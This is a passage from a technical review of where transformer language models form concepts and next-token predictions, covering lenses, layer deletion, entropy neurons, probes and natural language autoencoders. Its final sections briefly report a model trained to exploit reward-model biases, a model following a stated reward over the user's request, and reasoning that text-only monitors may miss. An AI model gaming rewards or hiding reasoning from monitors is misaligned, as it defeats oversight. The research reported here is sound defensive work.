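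Next-token accuracy is how often the model's actual next token is among the lens's top tokens. It is near zero through most of the early layers, rises slightly at the start of the workspace, then climbs slowly until it jumps in the last few layers. GPT-2 small may follow a similar pattern. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct token in the thousands in the early layers, around 400th near the end, and in single digits only at the last layer tested. The author counts this against the lens, but a model that converts concepts into the next word only in its last layers would produce the same numbers.

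Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values dominate a distribution. For the lens's scores $z_w$ over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the excess kurtosis is

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_w\left(\frac{z_w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4-3 .$$

If the scores follow a bell curve, as random noise would, the value is about zero. If ten out of 100,000 tokens score 20 standard deviations above the mean of the rest, and the rest follow a bell curve, the value is about 15. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the value stays near zero for the first third of the layers, rises at the start of the workspace and drops in the last few layers.

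Persistence is the measurement closest to whether a layer is tracking a topic. It is how often the lens's top token at one position is still the top token a few positions later, compared with shuffled positions. A topic should last longer than a next-word prediction, which should change at almost every position. Persistence is near chance in the early layers, rises sharply around L38, stays high across the workspace and falls back towards chance in the final layers.

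All four statistics come from the same lens, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Gurnee and colleagues raise this concern, and they also test where the workspace starts without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions from all of one to all of the other. In the early layers, the state changed smoothly with the blend. From about L38, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold. Something does seem to change at that depth, regardless of what the lens can read in earlier layers.

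The evidence for where the workspace ends is weaker. One measurement uses the model's weights to compare how strongly the next layer's MLP amplifies a lens vector and a random direction. The ratio is near 1 before L38, climbs to about 10 in the workspace and falls again in the final layers. This fits the idea that words in the middle of the network are for later layers to use, while words at the end are for output. But the measurement is only approximate, because an MLP's response to one direction depends on what else is in the residual stream. The researchers also concede that they placed the late boundary after looking at the statistics, without a principled definition of the difference between workspace and motor representations. The next token sometimes appears in the workspace too.

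These bands describe only the small part of the state that lines up with words. Gurnee and colleagues measured its share of the variance at 10 per cent at most, after subtracting the share that an equal number of random vectors explained. The features outside this part mostly concern grammar and bookkeeping, and may change differently across the same layers.

### Concepts before the output language

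An earlier study of translation provides evidence that a model can represent a concept before it selects the word. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, a family of Meta models trained on text that was about 90 per cent English. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" ("flower") for the model to translate as 花. They chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so the logit lens could give each version a probability at every layer.

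In the first half of the network, neither version of the word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply. The probability of the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook that of "flower" late and spiked in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in all three sizes of Llama-2, and in a fill-in-the-blank task written entirely in Chinese. Neither the prompt nor the answer contained English, so the model can't have copied the English word from the text. When the task was only to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the two versions rose together, although in the other languages tested English still tended to come first.

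Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely the whole state $h$ lines up with the vocabulary. Their "token energy" $E$ compares the state's cosines with the unembedding columns $u_w$ to those columns' cosines with one another:

$$E(h)^2=\frac{\text{average of }\cos^2(h,u_w)\text{ over tokens }w}{\text{average of }\cos^2(u_w,u_{w'})\text{ over pairs of tokens}} .$$

A typical token vector would score 100 per cent. In the 80-layer model, the energy was about 20 per cent in the first 40 layers, and the logit lens's distribution was close to uniform. In layers 41 to 70, the distribution became concentrated on fewer tokens and favoured English, but the energy hardly changed. In the last ten layers, the distribution shifted to favour Chinese, and the energy rose to 30 per cent.

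Wendler and colleagues prefer the reading that Llama-2's middle layers represent the concept of a flower mostly in directions unrelated to any token. On their account, the concept lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because the model saw so much English in training. The low token energy supports this reading. The alternative is that Llama-2 translates into English, works in English and then translates out again. A logit lens readout can't distinguish the two, because it can consist only of words, so the English word and a language-neutral concept near it would both appear as "flower".

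They also suggest that the last phase discards information irrelevant to the next token, but the evidence for this is weaker. Even after the rise, the energy was only 30 per cent of a typical token vector's, so much of the final state still pointed in other directions.

In later work, Gurnee and colleagues report a similar English intermediate in non-English text, and Nanda's group reproduced the multilingual result on Qwen. The Chinese phrases in Qwen's readouts suggest that the language that appears also depends on the model's vocabulary and training data. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens favours certain tokens, but a general bias towards English wouldn't explain why the lens picks out the *correct* English word. Researchers still disagree about whether the English word is itself a step in the computation. If it is, an intervention that removes what is specific to English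 but leaves the shared concept intact should damage the Chinese answer.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, skipped one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes near either end of the network did the most damage. Skipping or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, because the rest of the network then received states unlike any in its training. Changes to the middle layers did little harm, and swapping did less than skipping, which suggests that neighbouring layers do some work that doesn't depend on their order. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some models, but the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same.

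From these tests and other measurements, which in the revised version cover sixteen models from five families, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

- *Detokenisation*: the earliest layers join pieces of words into words and names.
- *Feature engineering*: the following layers build up properties of the text in its context.
- *Prediction ensembling*: from around the midpoint, many components together turn those properties into candidate next tokens.
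- *Residual sharpening*: in roughly the last tenth of the network, the model suppresses weak candidates and narrows its output.

The deletion and swapping tests separate only the sensitive layers at either end of the model from the more tolerant ones in the middle, so they would not give four stages on their own. The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling depends on three other measurements: the logit lens, whose distribution starts to narrow around the midpoint; a probe for word senses, which works best at about the same depth; and a count of neurons.

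An MLP neuron writes one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is, so it has a fixed pattern of direct effects on the tokens' scores. For most neurons, these effects are small and scattered. Lad and colleagues call a neuron a prediction neuron if it strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron if it strongly lowers them. Prediction neurons start to appear around the middle of the model, become most common about 85 per cent of the way through, and then decline. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the final layers, where the MLPs' outputs also become larger. In Microsoft's best-performing Phi models, nearly 15 per cent of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25 per cent are suppression neurons, several times the share in GPT-2 or Pythia.

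To test whether such neurons work as groups, the researchers trained probes to predict from GPT-2 XL's neuron activations whether the next token ends in "-ing". The best single suppression neurons did about as well as the model's own predictions, and combinations of prediction neurons did better. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on this one yes-or-no question, while the model had to choose among all tokens, but the result does show that the information is spread over many neurons.

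Lad and colleagues tested sharpening more directly by making models run a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the network consistently lowered the entropy of the output, meaning that the model spread its probability over fewer tokens. Repeating layers at 80 to 90 per cent of the network's depth also improved some benchmark scores. The late layers do make the model more certain, but the experiment repeats everything in them, so it can't show that the suppression neurons are responsible.

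### Whether the prediction forms late or becomes readable late

The logit lens misses predictions that earlier layers represent in different coordinates, so it can make the model appear to start predicting only in the third stage. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses on eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Near the beginning of the network, the tuned lens's first choice matched the model's final choice at about a fifth of positions or more, compared with about 1 per cent for the logit lens. Much of the next word's sudden appearance near the output is therefore due to a change of coordinates.

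The tuned lens learns from correlations, so it would get some predictions right from the current token alone, such as "York" after "New". This may make predictions appear to form in earlier layers than they do, while the logit lens makes them appear to form too late.

Lombardo and colleagues use the lenses mainly to study geometry. The lens at layer $\ell$ adds a correction $A_\ell h$ to the state $h$, and singular value decomposition, $A_\ell=U_\ell\Sigma_\ell V_\ell^\top$, ranks the directions in the stream by how strongly the lens corrects them. The top $k$ directions define a subspace for that layer. To compare it with the next layer's subspace, they average the cosines of the $k$ principal angles $\theta_r$ between the two:

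$$S_\ell=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r .$$

The score is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. It rises with depth, levels off and then falls, and the researchers divide the network at these two changes.

The first phase takes up about 20 per cent of the depth on average. The states spread into more dimensions and hold several candidate tokens at once, but the logit lens can't read them. In the second phase, about 59 per cent of the depth, the subspace is stable and one candidate becomes stronger than the others. The tuned lens's top token comes to match the final one at about 56 per cent of positions, compared with only 3 to 10 per cent for the logit lens. The third phase covers the last 21 per cent. Its layers write up to ten times as much to the residual stream, in fewer directions, and the MLPs contribute more than the attention heads. The subspace turns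 towards the unembedding's coordinates, and the logit lens's match rate rises to 30 to 50 per cent.

The large late updates may explain the switch in the counting example. If the last layers add a very large component for the next token, normalisation shrinks everything already in the stream, even if no layer erases it. "Consciousness" could drop out of the readout's top words while its direction remained in the state, so the readout alone can't show that the model has erased that direction.

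Deeper models in both families have a longer second phase, but the first and third phases take up nearly the same number of layers regardless of model size. If this holds generally, "the last tenth of the network" is a poor rule for finding the conversion to the next word, because a fixed number of layers is a smaller share of a deeper model.

The count of three phases warrants some caution because the procedure assumes a curve with a single hump and looks for one bend in each half of the network, so any curve of that shape would yield three phases. The curves do fit this assumption well in most of the models. But Lombardo and colleagues ran no interventions, and they describe their account of what each phase does as correlational.

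### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons in the last layer have a large effect on the output without favouring or suppressing any particular word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons", which earlier researchers had noticed, work. They have unusually large output weights but barely change the tokens' relative scores. They write to directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, and affect the output through the normalisation that comes before it.

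The toy model with three tokens can show the mechanism if its states get a fourth coordinate that is zero in every unembedding column. Let the state be $(2,1,0,0)$, and suppose normalisation leaves vectors of this length, $\sqrt5$, unchanged and shrinks longer ones to the same length. The scores for "yellow", "fruit" and "the" are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as before. If a neuron then adds $\sqrt{15}\approx 3.87$ to the fourth coordinate, the state becomes twice as long, so normalisation halves it and the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities are now about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so "yellow" is still the most likely token, but by a smaller margin.

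In GPT-2 small, the unembedding makes almost no use of about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those. Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by setting each neuron to its average activation, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held fixed. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons, but for entropy neurons it removed much of the effect of this change in activation, and in some cases most of it. Direct logit attribution usually treats the scale as fixed, so it would miss much of these neurons' effect. Similar neurons exist in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B.

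The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small makes the model slightly worse when its prediction is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active when a passage repeats, because the model is most confident then. Keeping the neuron from rising above its normal level during the repeat cut the output's entropy by up to 70 per cent. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activity close to its level on the first reading, so these heads evidently help activate it.

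Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of words in the training text. Those frequencies are a sensible fallback when the model is uncertain. Surprisingly, one such neuron in a Pythia model moves the output towards them by suppressing common words. This works because the model, on average, predicts common words even more often than they occur.

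These neurons suggest that the last layers do more than sharpen the prediction. Suppression neurons remove candidates, while entropy neurons spread probability back over those that remain, and both can act in the same layer. This fits Oskin's finding that most contributions to a prediction cancel. Layers that adjust confidence might also partly explain why GPT-2 kept its predictions when Lad and colleagues swapped its last two layers, because a change in confidence needn't change which token ranks first. Confidence is information beyond the next word, but it isn't semantic information in the sense used here, because a model can lower its confidence without keeping any record of what the text was about.

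### How sharp the boundaries are and whether they hold across models

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, looked for the depth at which a state stops resembling the current token and starts resembling the next one. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the change came on average around layer 17. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed similar transitions at different depths. Together with the other studies, this gives quite a wide range of answers:

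| Study | Models | Change | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | State becomes closer to the next token than to the current one | 65% |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models | Readout directions turn towards the unembedding | 79% on average |
| Wendler and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | Output language overtakes English | 88% |
| Lad and colleagues | Sixteen models | Prediction neurons decline and suppression neurons take over | 90% |
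| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lens readout switches to the next token | 92% |

The studies measured different things in different models, so their figures don't contradict one another. A state can come to resemble the next token well before that token dominates the predictions from every lens, and candidates can rank highest before the model has eliminated the alternatives. The change is gradual, so there are several reasonable points at which to say it has happened.

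The sources disagree about how sharp the boundaries are. The similarity scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 form clear blocks, but Gurnee and colleagues say that sampling only 25 layers exaggerates the edges. They add that some models have more gradual transitions or smaller blocks within the large ones. Hoel cites an analysis of open models that found no such sharp division. Lad and colleagues call their boundaries approximate and expect several stages to overlap within a single layer.

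Lys and colleagues offer a reason why averages might look smoother than the changes at individual tokens. In one passage about the Fourier transform, the state at "musical" still decoded to "musical" up to layer 20. At the next position, "chord" had disappeared from the readout by layer 11, and the word that followed it, "into", appeared by layer 18. If every token switched abruptly but at its own depth, the average over many tokens would still rise gradually. So the smooth curves of Lad and colleagues and of Lombardo and colleagues don't rule out sudden changes at individual tokens. The clear blocks in Claude don't show that tokens switch together either, because CKA compares the lens's vectors, which are the same for every input.

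In studies of other models, estimates of where the workspace ends vary much less than estimates of where it begins. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) places it at layers 6 to 37 of 40 in Qwen3-14B and at layers 8 to 59 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. For the latter model, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, put the start at layer 24. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses layers 19 to 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The starting points range from about an eighth of the depth to well over half, but every band ends within the last tenth. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the lens to models that take images as well as text. They found that concepts were readable and affected the answers in every model family they tried, although the internal organisation differed.

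A likely reason for the better agreement at the end is that training fixes the coordinates of the last state, whereas nothing comparable fixes where concepts should first become readable. Wang and Reid's study of Ouro-2.6B supports this. Ouro runs the same 48 layers four times in a row, and its training requires the state at the end of every pass to predict the next token. Ouro has four workspace bands and converts its state to a readable prediction after each one, whereas we would expect only one conversion if it simply happened at the end of a deep network.

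At the end of the third pass, 48 layers before the output, the KL divergence between the logit lens's distribution and the model's final one was at most 0.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). One layer before the output, it was 0.8 nats. Training made the state readable at particular points, and it is noticeably less readable even one layer away from them.

Ouro also recovers its concepts after each conversion. Wang and Reid gave it a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot" and followed the unstated concept "Italy" through the network. A Jacobian lens could carry "Italy" forward to the end of the same pass, but not from one pass into the next, although the concept was present in both. Each pass evidently rebuilds the concept nonlinearly. It could do so from information about Italy that survives in the word-like state at the end of the previous pass, or from the earlier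 words of the riddle, which attention can read again. An ordinary transformer has no further pass in which to rebuild concepts, so finding out how much its last states still hold requires testing those states directly.

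## What task information the late layers carry

In 2019, tests on BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, suggested that later layers carry more information about meaning. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah probed its layers and found surface properties such as sentence length near the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning near the top. Tenney, Das and Pavlick found a similar order from earlier to later layers, with parts of speech first, then grammatical structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. They also found that information about meaning was spread across nearly the whole network, not confined to the top layers.

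These results are now mostly of historical interest. BERT has at most 24 layers, reads the words on both sides of each position and doesn't write text from left to right. In broader tests on newer models, the best layer is usually well before the final one.

### Middle layers as summaries of a text

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used the output of every layer as a text embedding, a vector that stands for a whole text. They scored the embeddings on 32 standard benchmark tasks, which involve classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking candidates by relevance. The models included BERT, the next-token transformers Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer scored higher than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

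Comparing the last layer with the best of all the others is a little unfair, because noise alone would put one of them ahead. Noise could explain a gain of 2 per cent, but it can't plausibly explain one of 16 per cent, or why the best layer is so often near the middle. The 2025 review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* adds supporting evidence from multilingual models in which the similarity between representations of different languages grew until about three-quarters of the depth and then declined. This fits Wendler and colleagues' finding that Llama-2 settles on the output language in its late layers.

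A worse embedding can contain as much information as a better one. Suppose a state has four coordinates, two for the topics fruit and law and two for the next words "the" and "a". In a middle layer, two texts about fruit have the states $(1,0,0.2,0)$ and $(1,0,0,0.2)$, because different words come next, and a text about law has $(0,1,0.2,0)$. The first fruit text has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the second and 0.04 with the law text. If the late layers raise the next-word coordinate from 0.2 to 3 and leave the topic coordinates unchanged, the similarity between the fruit texts falls to 0.1, and the first fruit text's similarity to the law text rises to 0.9.

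A search engine built on the late states would group texts by their next word, even though a linear probe could still recover the topic perfectly. Lombardo and colleagues found that the last layers make unusually large updates, so real models may well behave similarly. Removing the next-word directions from the last layer and scoring it again would test this.

### How the training objective shapes the last layer

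A next-token model has to end in word scores, so training has no direct reason to keep the topic in the last state beyond what the next word requires. An embedding model has to end in a description of content. A common way to train one is a contrastive loss, which compares the last state $z$ for one text with the state $z^{+}$ for a matching text and the states $z_k^{-}$ for unrelated texts:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(z,z^{+})/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z,z^{+})/\tau}+\sum_k e^{\cos(z,z_k^{-})/\tau}} .$$

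The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. When $\tau=1$, the two fruit texts are the matching pair and the law text is the only unrelated one, the loss is 0.33 for the middle-layer states in the example and 1.17 for the late-layer states. Training on this loss would therefore shrink the next-word coordinates that next-token training enlarges.

Image models provide some evidence that the training objective matters. Skean and colleagues probed five on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In four models, accuracy rose through to the last layer. One of these had learned from labels, two by reconstructing hidden patches of an image, and one by matching altered views of the same image. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of the fifth model, AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts text.

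Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training, in which the model always predicts the next piece of the input, produces the peak in the middle layers for both words and images. But the five models they compare differ in more than their training objective, so the comparison isn't controlled, and a test of predicting labels favours the model that was trained on labels. BERT also counts against the conclusion, because its middle layers outperform its last one even though it isn't autoregressive.

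The difference may depend on whether the last state itself has to become a prediction of a particular piece of the input. That would explain BERT and AIM. It would also explain MAE, one of the two patch-reconstructing models, because MAE passes its last state to a separate decoder for reconstruction. It doesn't explain the other, BEiT, which predicts the hidden patches from its last layer and still has its best accuracy there.

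Skean and colleagues connect the peak to compression. For the states of all the tokens in one prompt, let $p_i$ be the share of their total squared length that lies along the $i$-th principal direction. The entropy is

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i ,$$

which is 0 if all the states lie along one direction and $\log 4\approx 1.39$ if they spread evenly over four. In Pythia it dips in the middle layers, while in BERT it stays high throughout. The researchers interpret the dip as the model discarding detail. If the states at different positions become more alike because they share the gist of the text, it would make sense for the same layers to give good embeddings. But entropy measures only how much the states vary, so it can't distinguish a shared topic from a shared format.

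Further training can change this profile. Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and written-out reasoning, keeps higher entropy than Qwen 2.5. Skean and colleagues take this as a sign that training on reasoning preserves context, though the comparison can't separate the effects of the reasoning examples and the extra mathematics.

Retraining a next-token model as an embedding model doesn't fully move the best layer to the end. LLM2Vec does this by making attention bidirectional and then training the model further. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports that one of its intermediate layers still beat the last by at least 2 per cent. A gain that small could partly come from picking the best layer, but a short period of retraining may also leave much of the old conversion to words in place. A model trained from the start to match content, such as CLIP, which learned to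 match images with captions, has no such conversion to undo, so findings about CLIP's last attention layers may not carry over to a language model.

### Three explanations for a successful late probe

Suppose a model reads "The film was a delight from start to finish. Sentiment:" and is about to answer "positive". A researcher trains a linear probe on a late layer at the last position to predict whether the reviewer liked the film, and the probe is always right. The model may be using information about the reviewer's attitude at this layer to choose its answer. That information may also remain from earlier layers without any later component using it. Or the probe may be detecting only that the model is about to output "positive".

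A probe's accuracy can't distinguish a late state that records the reviewer's attitude from one that only encodes the output word. Suppose a state has three coordinates. The first two align with the unembedding columns for "positive" and "negative", and the third records the reviewer's attitude and has zero weight in both columns. A favourable review gives the late state $(3,0,1)$ and an unfavourable one gives $(0,3,-1)$. A simple probe whose weights are the difference between these states, $(3,-3,2)$, scores the reviews $11$ and $-11$. If the attitude coordinate were zero in both states, the scores would be $9$ and $-9$, and the probe would still classify both reviews correctly.

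To separate the attitude from the answer, the researcher can change the instructions so that the model must answer "negative" when the reviewer liked the film. If the model complies, the favourable review now gives $(0,3,1)$. The old probe scores it $-7$ and gets it wrong, although the attitude coordinate hasn't changed, so this failure doesn't show that the attitude is missing. The researcher needs a new probe, trained on an even mix of both sets of instructions. The average state is $(1.5,1.5,1)$ for favourable reviews and $(1.5,1.5,-1)$ for unfavourable ones, and their difference, $(0,0,2)$, is the new probe. It gives no weight to the answer word, so it would do no better than chance if the state held only the answer.

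The new probe should be linear, because a more flexible one could itself compute the attitude from the answer word and a trace of the instructions. The linear probe still needs the control task with random labels.

Testing whether the model uses the attitude requires an intervention. We can flip the attitude coordinate from 1 to $-1$ and see whether the answer changes. The direction has to come from the balanced probe, because moving the state along $(3,-3,2)$ would change the answer words directly, so a changed answer wouldn't show that the model uses the attitude.

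| Explanation for the late probe's success | Balanced probe | Flipping the attitude direction |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the attitude | Succeeds | Changes the answer |
| The attitude is left over | Succeeds | Doesn't change the answer |
| The answer gives it away | At chance | Nothing to flip |

As with ablation, an unchanged answer isn't conclusive, because the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. The result also depends on depth, as it did for the banana's colour, because the flip may do nothing once the model has converted the attitude into an answer. After the last layer, only the normalisation and the unembedding use the state, so anything there that the unembedding doesn't use is left over by definition, apart from its possible effect on the state's length.

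Late-layer states can also affect text beyond the next word. If the model goes on to explain its verdict, heads at later positions can attend to the position where it chose "positive". A head in a late layer reads the states that enter that layer, so an attitude recorded there could still shape the explanation. No head reads the output of the last layer, so that output can affect later text only through the token the model picks. Content that the next word doesn't need could therefore be useful in the late layers before the last, but not in the final output.

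### Rules that carry over to new words

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They wrote word sequences that each follow one of six patterns. For example, the pattern ABBA gives "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another that shares no words with it. The model saw two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third, and a linear probe had to identify the pattern. The researchers trained the probe on one vocabulary and tested it on the other, so recognising particular answer words did not help.

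Guessing at random among the six patterns would be right one time in six. The visible three-word fragment narrows the six to two, so a probe that used only the fragment would be right about half the time. To do better, the probe would need information that the model has taken from the complete examples.

In Qwen3-8B-Base, the probe transferred best in the middle layers. A second probe, for identifying the last visible word, did worse at about the same depth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers turn information about particular words into rules that no longer depend on them. Four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families showed the same broad pattern, though the exact depth varied.

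It would be easy to read this as evidence that the rule disappears towards the end, but the probes don't test that. Their input was the update that each layer adds,

$$\Delta_\ell=x^{\ell+1}-x^{\ell},$$

and not the whole state. A drop in the late layers means that those layers add less about the rule in a form that transfers. What the middle layers wrote could still be in the stream. Zhang and colleagues did compare whole states between the two vocabularies with a version of CKA, and the match was also best in the middle. But this comparison depends on distances between states, so a large next-word component could lower it in the way that it lowered the similarity of the fruit texts.

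They also skipped layers and measured how much the later layers' updates changed. Skipping middle layers caused the largest changes, which supports the idea that later layers depend on the middle of the network. But we can learn little about the final layers from this measure, because it leaves out what a layer contributes directly to the word scores, and the last layer has no later layers to affect.

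### Whether the model needs a layer

Another approach is to delete a layer and count wrong answers. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, define a layer's relevance as the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappears with it. If the model has accuracy $a$, the model without layer $\ell$ has accuracy $a_{-\ell}$, and guessing gives $r$, the relevance is

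$$R_\ell=1-\frac{\max(a_{-\ell}-r,\,0)}{\max(a-r,\,0)} .$$

If deleting a layer lowers accuracy from 80 to 36 per cent on a test where guessing gives 25, the model loses 44 of its 55 points above chance, so the layer's relevance is 0.8. A negative relevance means the model does better without the layer.

The usual shortcut for judging a layer's importance is to compute the cosine similarity between its input and output, and to treat the layer as unimportant if it barely changes the direction of the state. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. For example, if a layer changes the state from $(10,0)$ to $(10,0.1)$, the similarity is 0.99995, so the layer appears to do almost nothing. But if a later layer multiplies the second coordinate by a thousand, that small change may decide the answer.

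Similarly, in OLMo, an open model with 32 layers, layer 16 is among the less relevant layers by cosine similarity, but deleting it reduced accuracy by an average of 66 per cent across ten datasets. Across the middle 28 layers of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, the correlation between the two measures was moderate at best ($-0.46$ in Pythia) and very weak in OLMo ($-0.15$). The proof also covers the reverse case, in which a layer makes a large change in directions that don't affect the answer. The large updates that Lombardo and colleagues measured near the output therefore don't by themselves show that those layers are important.

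A layer's relevance also depends on the task. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered its accuracy by about 41 per cent on a mathematics dataset and about 1 per cent on a coding one. Deleting Mistral's layer 23, in the last third of its 32 layers, raised accuracy on the mathematics dataset by about 25 per cent and lowered it on the coding one by about 6 per cent. Gromov and colleagues had earlier argued that reasoning requires the deeper layers while recalling facts mostly doesn't. They ranked layers by cosine similarity. When Hinostroza and colleagues ranked them by accuracy instead, Llama 3 8B stayed above 75 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with 22 per cent of its layers removed.

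Hinostroza and colleagues left the first two and last two layers out of the correlations because the model clearly needs them. But a layer can be necessary without adding any information about meaning. Without the layers that convert its state into words, a model would answer badly even if that state still contained everything required for the right answer. Deletion measures a layer's effect on the output, while a balanced probe measures what the stream contains at that point, so neither method can replace the other.

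### Turning activations into sentences

Both approaches require a researcher to choose a property or a task in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training a model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a short explanation. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, predicts the original activation from the explanation.

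The researchers first train both parts on summaries written by Claude, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. They then train the two together to reduce the squared distance between the activation $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat h$. The share of variance recovered is

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar h$ and the reconstructions at 0.15 from the originals, the share is 0.7. It was around 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The Jacobian lens's word directions accounted for at most a tenth of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the comparison isn't like for like. An explanation can run to hundreds of tokens, and a large network turns it back into a vector.

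For the same reason, the share of variance doesn't measure how accurate the explanation is. If the verbaliser copied the model's input, the reconstructor could compute nearly the same activation from that text, and the explanation would reveal nothing new. Explanations sometimes quote the input, although the training texts are too long for the verbaliser to copy in full.

In most of the experiments, the activations came from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, where the late layers begin. This is well before the layers that mainly predict the next word, so the method has mainly shown what information enters the late layers. One comparison between depths suggests that some content changes before that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score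 a model's answers during training. Explanations of activations from just before the midpoint mentioned reward-model bias in general. Explanations from two-thirds of the way through often named particular biases but not the general idea. The specific behaviour may have replaced the general idea by then, although a topic's absence from an explanation is weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

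The explanations can also include content unrelated to the next word. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Explanations of its activations mentioned Russian well before the model produced any. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

To test whether the model uses what an explanation describes, the researchers edited the explanation and turned it back into a vector. Opus 4.6 read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had to complete a rhyming couplet. At the line break, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, reconstructed both versions and took the difference $\Delta$. They then added it to the model's state at the line break:

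$$h\;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme.

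A vector that only made "mouse" more likely would produce much the same result. In a further experiment, the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at a single token of the prompt and added the resulting vector there. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. The edit changed the description of the reward and not which number to choose, so the vector is less likely to have worked by simply promoting an output word. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

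The verbaliser's explanations also often contained false claims, and further training didn't make these rarer. For example, its explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

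These checks work for claims about the input, which anyone can read, but not for claims about what the model was planning. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain, much as the tuned lens can report an answer before the model has reached it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the explanations to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

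Anthropic now relies on such methods for more than research, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only its text may miss more (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

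## What early attention heads do

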